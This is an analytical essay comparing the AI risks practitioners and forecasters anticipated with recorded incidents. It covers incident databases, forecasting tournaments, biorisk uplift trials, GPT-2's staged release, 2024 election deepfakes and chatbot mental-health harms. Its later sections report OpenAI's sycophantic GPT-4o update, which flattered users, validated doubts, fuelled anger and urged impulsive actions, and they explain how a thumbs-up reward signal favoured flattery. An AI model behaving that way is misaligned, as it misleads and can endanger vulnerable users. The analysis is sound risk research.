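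Rao and colleagues also interpret gaps between researchers' entries and recorded incidents differently depending on their direction. Socioeconomic and environmental harm is five times as common among researchers' entries as among incidents, and they call this emphasis forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. Malicious use is less common among researchers' entries than among incidents, and they call this a blind spot. Both interpretations could be right, but they treat the incident record as incomplete in the first case and as the standard in the second, even though it is biased towards what journalists report. Slow harms such as emotional reliance on chatbots are also hard to judge from this record, because the overreliance category contains only 13 incidents.

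The comparison is also dated. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 1.25 million model cards, nearly three times as many as in July 2024. In the incident database, malicious use has overtaken bias as the largest category, and fraud, scams and manipulation make up the vast majority of it, according to MIT's overview. MIT's timeline shows that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness fell. If model cards haven't changed, the gap between the risks developers list and the harms recorded is now wider.

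Whether researchers worry too much or too little about a risk also depends on which collection of incidents is used for comparison. In *RiskNet* (2026), a set of incidents drawn from news, 18% concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with under 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues used. The researchers gave this type of risk 5% of their entries, which is too few judged by *RiskNet* and too many judged by the other collection.

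### People harmed by AI they never used

Many recorded incidents involve systems quite unlike the models on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it covers only AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers reviewed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and noted who was harmed, what the harm was, and every failure that contributed.

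Most of the incidents arose from how people used the AI. Li and colleagues recorded use-related failures 301 times, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and nine for release. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 56. Another 80 involved people using AI where others expected human work or hadn't agreed to its use.

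Most incidents harmed someone who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a magazine whose editors struggled to handle the volume of AI-generated submissions. This complicates triage by use, because a reviewer who pictures a customer using a voice-cloning app may never think of the stranger who gets a call in the cloned voice. Testing the app on customers won't help much either, because those tests don't include the people who receive the calls.

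These findings support the idea that developers pay too little attention to malicious use, but the gap may partly reflect differences in the types of output covered. Malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. Only 17% of the risks in Rao and colleagues' catalog involve models with non-text output, whereas 56% of the generative AI incidents involved images, audio, video or a mixture. A developer who warns that a text model may make false statements, but doesn't mention deepfakes, may be describing that model's risks accurately.

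Reporting bias makes the 40% an unreliable estimate of how often malicious use contributes to harm, and Li and colleagues warn that the bias may especially inflate the count of deepfakes. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

An earlier study of 639 incidents reached nearly opposite conclusions. It found that most harms fell on the person using the system and that most weren't malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. Some of the difference could also come from the earlier study's use of language models to classify the incidents.

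### Failures that embarrass the company

The pattern is different again for harms to the organisation that offers the AI. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot or similar text system had caused trouble for its deployer. They attributed 76% of these failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to other technical flaws. In 87% of cases, the main damage was to the deployer's reputation.

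Misinformation and fabrication made up 33% of the hazards that Le Jeune and colleagues identified, while bias and discrimination made up 8%. On this evidence, developers are right to emphasise technical failure, but their emphasis on bias looks even more excessive than it does when compared with the catalog.

However, the way Le Jeune and colleagues chose the conversations favours that result. They included only cases where the deployer was harmed and at least much of the conversation was public. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write a convincing letter to a pensioner would not qualify, because the pensioner loses the money and nobody publishes the chat. The 87% also partly reflects selection, since a failure that reaches the news is bad publicity almost by definition. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

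They also used the conversations to test moderation tools, which are built to detect dangers their makers chose in advance. OpenAI's tool flagged only eight of the 68 bad conversations, though it raised no false alarms on corrected versions of them. LLM Guard flagged 52 but also raised 35 false alarms. Many such tools cannot check facts, so they miss false statements, the most common hazard in the collection. In this case, expected and recorded harms differ partly because some harms are easier to detect than others.

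### What developers raise and what they rate as important

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 downstream developers and surveyed 86 other practitioners instead of reading what practitioners had published. Downstream developers build software on models that someone else has trained, so they are closer to the final use than many people who write model cards. Gao and colleagues then sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, downloaded in January 2025, by the concerns raised in the interviews.

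| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 31% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 28% |
| Problems in data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 8% |
| Poor data management | 4 | 4.35 | 3% |
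| Privacy leaks from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |
| Problems in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

Only five interviewees raised malicious use, which fits the catalog. But when asked about it in the survey, 87% of respondents called it very or extremely important. The interviewees and respondents were different people, so the comparison isn't exact. It still suggests that many practitioners recognise malicious use as a serious risk when prompted, even if they don't raise it themselves, so "blind spot" is too strong a term.

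The survey is weak evidence of good judgment, though, because respondents rated all eight concerns as important, with averages between 4.21 and 4.56. The three highest-rated concerns each appear in 8% of incidents or fewer, while the three lowest-rated each appear in more than 30%. This mismatch is partly because developers focus on causes and news reports describe symptoms. For example, the news may report that a hiring tool is biased when its developer would see a problem with the data it learned from.

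The study also casts doubt on the claim that developers overweight technical failure. Rao and colleagues classified 24% of incidents as technical failures, well below the category's 37% share of developers' mentions. Gao and colleagues found reliability problems in 50% of nearly the same set of incidents. The two studies' categories differ somewhat, but Gao and colleagues also allowed several labels per incident, whereas Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for only one. When a driver trusts a faulty autopilot and crashes, both the fault and the misplaced trust contribute, but a single label can record only one of them. Whether developers appear to worry too much about technical failure therefore depends partly on how many labels each incident can have.

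The interviews also cannot show that developers ignore wider social harm, because when participants raised indirect harms such as carbon emissions, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures.

### Warnings that came before the harm

A fairer test of foresight is whether an organisation warned of a risk before an incident of that kind occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. The paper identifies 1,901 AI incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, and sorts the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk.

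In 45% of cases the company had already disclosed the type of risk. The figure was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 1% for broad social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For fraud and manipulation it works out to about 44%. These companies were about as likely to have warned of fraud as of AI risks in general, which is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole overlooks fraud.

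A company can score well on this test just by warning about many things. To allow for that, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. Chance alone would have matched 54% of system failures, not far below the actual 62%. It would also have matched 29% of social harms, so the actual rate of 1% reflects a real omission.

However, a company may foresee harm to the public and still leave it out of these filings, which lawyers write for investors, because it expects no lawsuit or lost sales. The filings have become more comprehensive since 2022, when 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. By the first half of 2026 this had fallen to 26%. Some of that improvement may reflect better foresight, but a company that eventually lists all 24 types of risk will never miss an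 incident on this measure, even if nobody there can tell which of its products is dangerous.

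## Forecasts and public warnings checked against events

Company filings show whether a firm mentioned a type of risk before an incident, but not how likely the firm thought it was. In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and organisers can score the estimates once that date passes. Most of these forecasters weren't chosen because they build or review AI systems, so their scores are only indirect evidence about practitioners. But they had time to think and knew that someone would check their answers, so if they misjudged what AI would do, a reviewer with ten minutes could easily do the same.

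### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

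| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table is slightly weaker evidence against the forecasters than it appears, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would miss all four, so the misses are closer to one error than to four.

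Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why they did no better overall. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

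Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. They did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Like a reviewer who never flags anything, the "no change" rule scores well but misses the rare case that matters. Combining people's answers improved accuracy more than choosing the right people did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

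The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose estimates of long-run risk to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A reviewer who correctly predicts what next year's models can do has therefore not shown good judgment about rare disasters, and neither has one who dismisses such disasters.

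Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where their forecasts would be scored soon. They also overestimated how worried others were. In a later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI examined the risk together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

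### Have forecasters caught up?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Yearly feedback may have been enough to improve the forecasts of people who followed the field closely, though two years is a short record.

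Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and the social network X. Some 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, making this the group closest to practitioners in any of these contests. They were also unusually worried, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

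The forecasters' median predictions were almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on a set of machine learning problems, and slightly too high on a programming test. Their biggest miss was on Cybench, the test most directly connected with danger, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. They expected a top score of 62%, and the best model reached 82%. Some had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so part of the error was about company behavior rather than AI capability.

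The forecasters also misjudged people's reactions. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Combined revenue at three leading AI companies was almost double the forecast. People who know what models can do can still be poor at predicting how customers and voters will respond.

Even so, AI nearly reached one forecast for the end of 2026 within weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the organisers of the 2022 tournament now collect monthly predictions from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The length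 was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From capability to danger

Underestimating what AI can do leads people to underestimate how dangerous it will be, because many of the dangers require some particular ability. Anyone estimating the chance of a harm has to combine two cases:

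P(harm) = P(ability) × P(harm | ability) + P(no ability) × P(harm | no ability)

Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI gains a certain skill and 0.2% if it doesn't, and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI gains the skill in time. The forecaster's overall estimate is 0.33%. If AI then gains the skill, the estimate rises to 1.5% by the forecaster's own figures, more than four times as much, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about epidemics.

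The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

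The experts were badly wrong about when AI would pass the test, and by their own reasoning the risk was five times what they had said. It is unclear whether anyone's estimate rose to match. When the Institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, after the AI had passed, the median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The wording also differed, and some respondents may not have known about the result. Still, how people say they would judge the risk if AI could do something may be a poor guide to how they judge it after AI can do it.

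A single year will not show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better figure. Both mean that an epidemic in 2028 is very unlikely, so a year without one would fit either.

An AI system can be capable without being very dangerous, for several reasons. A high test score may overstate how much the system helps a person with a real task. Safeguards can also limit the damage a capable system does. In one scenario, where AI gave a dangerous laboratory skill to half of non-experts, experts' median estimate of the epidemic risk was 1.25%. With stronger protections on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Sometimes people who want to cause harm already have a cheap way to do it, so a new tool adds little.

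### A trial that surprised the experts

A randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models that score highly on biology tests also give novices practical help. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

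The Forecasting Research Institute had collected predictions before anyone knew the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the study would succeed (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
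| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, even for novices who had no AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the size of their error is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that technical experts are good judges of what amateurs can do with a tool. Reviewers of AI systems often have to make that judgment.

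The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but less clearly wrong about how much AI would multiply a novice's chances. Their medians implied that AI would roughly double those chances, and too few people succeeded for the trial to rule this out (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence, and their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though it was possible that AI gave no benefit.

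AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Someone who had seen only these results would expect AI to help far more in a laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

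The trial also tested systems that companies have since replaced. A member of the research team, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. The results depended on how participants used the AI as well as on what it could do, and 40% of participants never uploaded an image to it. The trial also covered only one route to harm, a novice working alone. The same author still concludes that the risk in this area was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

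Epoch AI's results appear to contradict this. Its forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that people had underestimated how much AI would help non-experts. The discrepancy may be partly because Epoch AI had a later model, GPT-5.2, in mind. But a company's rating of its own model also measures something different from a count of people who completed a task, so a practitioner who was worried about AI and biology in early 2025 would look far-sighted judged by the rating and alarmist judged by the count.

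Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also agreed much more closely than before. When asked what percentage of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They had all just seen the same number, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

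### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

When no harm follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong or too early, or people may have acted on it in time. If people averted the harm, it should appear where nobody took precautions. If the warning was too early, the harm should appear as AI systems improve. If the warning was wrong, the harm should appear in neither case.

In early 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable text, and published only a small version. One of the main reasons was that people might use the full model to produce misinformation. This was a practitioner judgment in the strict sense, made by the people who built the system. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models got larger. Bigger versions followed in May and August.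 The *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said the plan for the largest version could change if partners found a problem or someone misused the August version.

OpenAI released the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that survey participants gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", beyond some discussion of the model's potential for spam and phishing.

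It is hard to argue that the delay averted a disaster. Anyone could download the model from November, and if OpenAI's caution alone had been preventing a surge in machine-written misinformation, that surge should have followed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that other researchers had also rebuilt the model, in whole or in part, during 2019. One of them announced plans to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

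The warning looks wrong as a prediction about GPT-2 itself, but it could still be called early for some harms. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent. This has held up fairly well for fraud. Fraud, scams and manipulation now dominate the malicious uses in the AI Incident Database, although many of those cases involve cloned voices or faked video rather than text. There is much less evidence that it has held up for political misinformation, the harm that featured most in 2019.

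Calling a warning "early" is also too easy a defence, because AI keeps improving and people can say this of almost any warning that has not yet come true. The defence is only useful if the warning named a harm and gave some idea of when it would happen or what a system would have to be able to do first. OpenAI's remark about reliability loosely meets that standard.

OpenAI may not have meant its decision to delay the text generator mainly as a prediction. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, praised the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Both views seem reasonable. Delaying a text generator for nine months was a low-stakes way to practice, but a company that raises the alarm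 over a harmless model may find it harder to get attention for a dangerous one.

A developer's decision to withhold a model shows what the developer believes, but whether that belief is right depends on what the model can do and what happens once people have it. When Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model in 2026, some members of the Institute's expert panel took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. By that reasoning, OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in 2019 would have been evidence of the same thing.

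### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was making it worse. After that year's elections around the globe, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in elections that *WIRED* magazine had collected. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

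They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of the campaign material was meant to improve a candidate's presentation rather than spread false information. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish a presenter.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. In the best-known case, a phone message used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Because the message was a fixed recording, an impersonator could have made it. One American project that tracked election misinformation found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing tricks, as AI-made items.

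Precautions may have done some good. Regulators fined the man behind the Biden call $6 million, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. But limits on AI can't explain why the feared flood of deception didn't have more effect, because a propagandist shut out of AI tools could have bought a similar fake for the price of a cheap flight. Kapoor and Narayanan think the real constraints are that spreading a false story is harder than making one, and that the people who believe it mostly agree with its message already.

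The review covers only fakes that somebody recognised as AI, so it might miss the most successful ones. Cost per item is also a poor guide to how much AI would help someone who wants ten thousand different messages, which is where it would save the most money. Neither the intent behind a fake nor its price shows whether it changed anyone's vote. Kapoor and Narayanan had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were judging their own forecast. However, they made it in advance, which most commentators on either side did not do.

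Later work supports Kapoor and Narayanan on how campaigns use AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that AI-made political content differed from what journalists, fact-checkers and others on the front line had expected. Influencers and political consultants often made the use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. These motives differ from the common explanation, shared by Kapoor and Narayanan, that limits on quality, cost and distribution hold deepfakes back.

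The 2024 warning was therefore mostly wrong about how AI would affect elections that year, though it could still prove right about later ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect better tools to make little difference because they don't increase the demand for lies, but the 78 cases they studied involved the tools of 2024. Many experts haven't been persuaded. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists that included risk and governance staff at large companies, false information was still among the five risks with the most severe expected harm.

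A broader warning that deepfakes would hurt people would have been much more accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four scam videos in the collection because fraud works differently. A convincing video can cost a victim their savings whether or not the false story spreads, and a better fake may well do more damage. They also count sexual images made without consent among the technology's real dangers. A reviewer who felt uneasy about a face-swapping app in 2023 and cited elections may have been right to flag it, though fraud and sexual images turned out to be stronger reasons.

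### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panellists' estimates of the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The panellists answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

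The public was the least worried of the three groups on this question, although it worries more than experts in most comparisons of risk ratings. The superforecasters were the most worried, even though they had been less alarmed about AI than specialists in 2022. The threshold of 50 deaths is far below human extinction, so a person can expect an event of that size and dismiss extinction without contradiction.

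Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, it had a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of the event happening gives overall chances of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

The experts in the MIT survey were much more pessimistic. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for each of 18 types of AI risk, if organisations carried on as they were. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or the collapse of something like democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, and the survey counts harms that the panel's question leaves out. Even so, the survey's estimates are hard to reconcile with the panel's.

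Forecasters most often expected a major event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. It may be hard to tell whether such an event has happened. The AI Incident Database includes the strike on an Iranian school, which reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system, and anyone scoring that case must decide how much of the blame to assign to the AI. A smaller problem of this kind has already come up with the panel's forecast of a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because both models had already been released.

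The 62% forecast may not be scored until 2050, and a single event would barely show whether it was more accurate than the superforecasters' 70%. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

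## Harm from everyday chatbot use

A chatbot could contribute to 50 suicides in 50 different towns without ever causing the kind of single deadly event that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict. A reviewer who read any one of its answers might see nothing wrong.

### Why conversation passes triage

A company launching a general chatbot can expect people to use it for recipes, tax questions, homework and many other things. These uses don't resemble hiring or policing, and the EU's AI Act requires little of ordinary chatbots beyond disclosure.

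OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, found that most conversations were about everyday tasks. But about 15% seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI estimate leaked to The New York Times and reported by Faisal (2026) in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people. In a study reported by Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress.

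A chatbot can harm a user even when each of its answers is unobjectionable. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on chatbots designed to seem caring and human, describes cases in which every output was "fluent, warm, and locally appropriate" and the harm came from the pattern of exchanges. For example, a chatbot might agree with a lonely user that a friend has let them down, which may be true. If it does this about a different friend every week for a year, the user may end up with nobody else to talk to. A reviewer who checked those answers one at a time would probably approve them all.

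### A small share of a billion people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, 2025). By September 2026 it had more than a billion (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The last column below assumes that the shares haven't changed, but they may have, because OpenAI has since changed its models.

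| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

A reviewer could easily miss signs of serious mental health problems in chatbot messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, and signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%. Someone who read 1,000 random messages would have about a 90% chance of seeing no possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a 61% chance of seeing no signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

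These figures give a rough idea of how many people a poor answer could badly affect. If one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a reply that made matters worse, that would be 1,500 people a week. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any group of a billion people includes many in crisis, whatever software they use.

OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates are also fragile because the signs are so rare. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the measured share would be 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%.

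Chatbots may also prevent some harm. *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a study with data from late 2021 in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what those users would have done without the chatbot, and the same is true in many cases where a family blames a chatbot for a death.

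### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to the use of memory and newer data, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

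Some invented numbers show how a new signal can reverse the result. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weighted 90% to 10% | Total, weighted 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The main signal prefers the frank answer in both cases, but with the second set of weights the training rewards flattery.

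Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured it.

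Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

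In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, the company promised to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

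### Hunches against measurements

By OpenAI's account, some testers sensed a problem they didn't name, but the company overruled them because its measurements, including an A/B test, looked good. Those measurements couldn't show whether the testers were right. People tend to like a chatbot more when it is more helpful or more flattering, so the A/B test would have looked good in either case.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account in The New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the model's excessive validation and its tendency to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the Times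 is right, these practitioners had identified the danger and could describe it, so the company overruled a specific warning, not just a vague feeling.

One case can't show that companies should trust their testers over their data, because a company has little reason to publish an account of a hunch that turned out to be wrong. If testers had felt uneasy about ten of the last 20 updates and only this one had gone badly, the public would not have heard about the nine false alarms. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, but doesn't say how the testers felt about the others.

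In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A company that stopped every launch that felt odd to someone might therefore release very little. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and argues that with so many, it is easy to assume they cover everything that matters.

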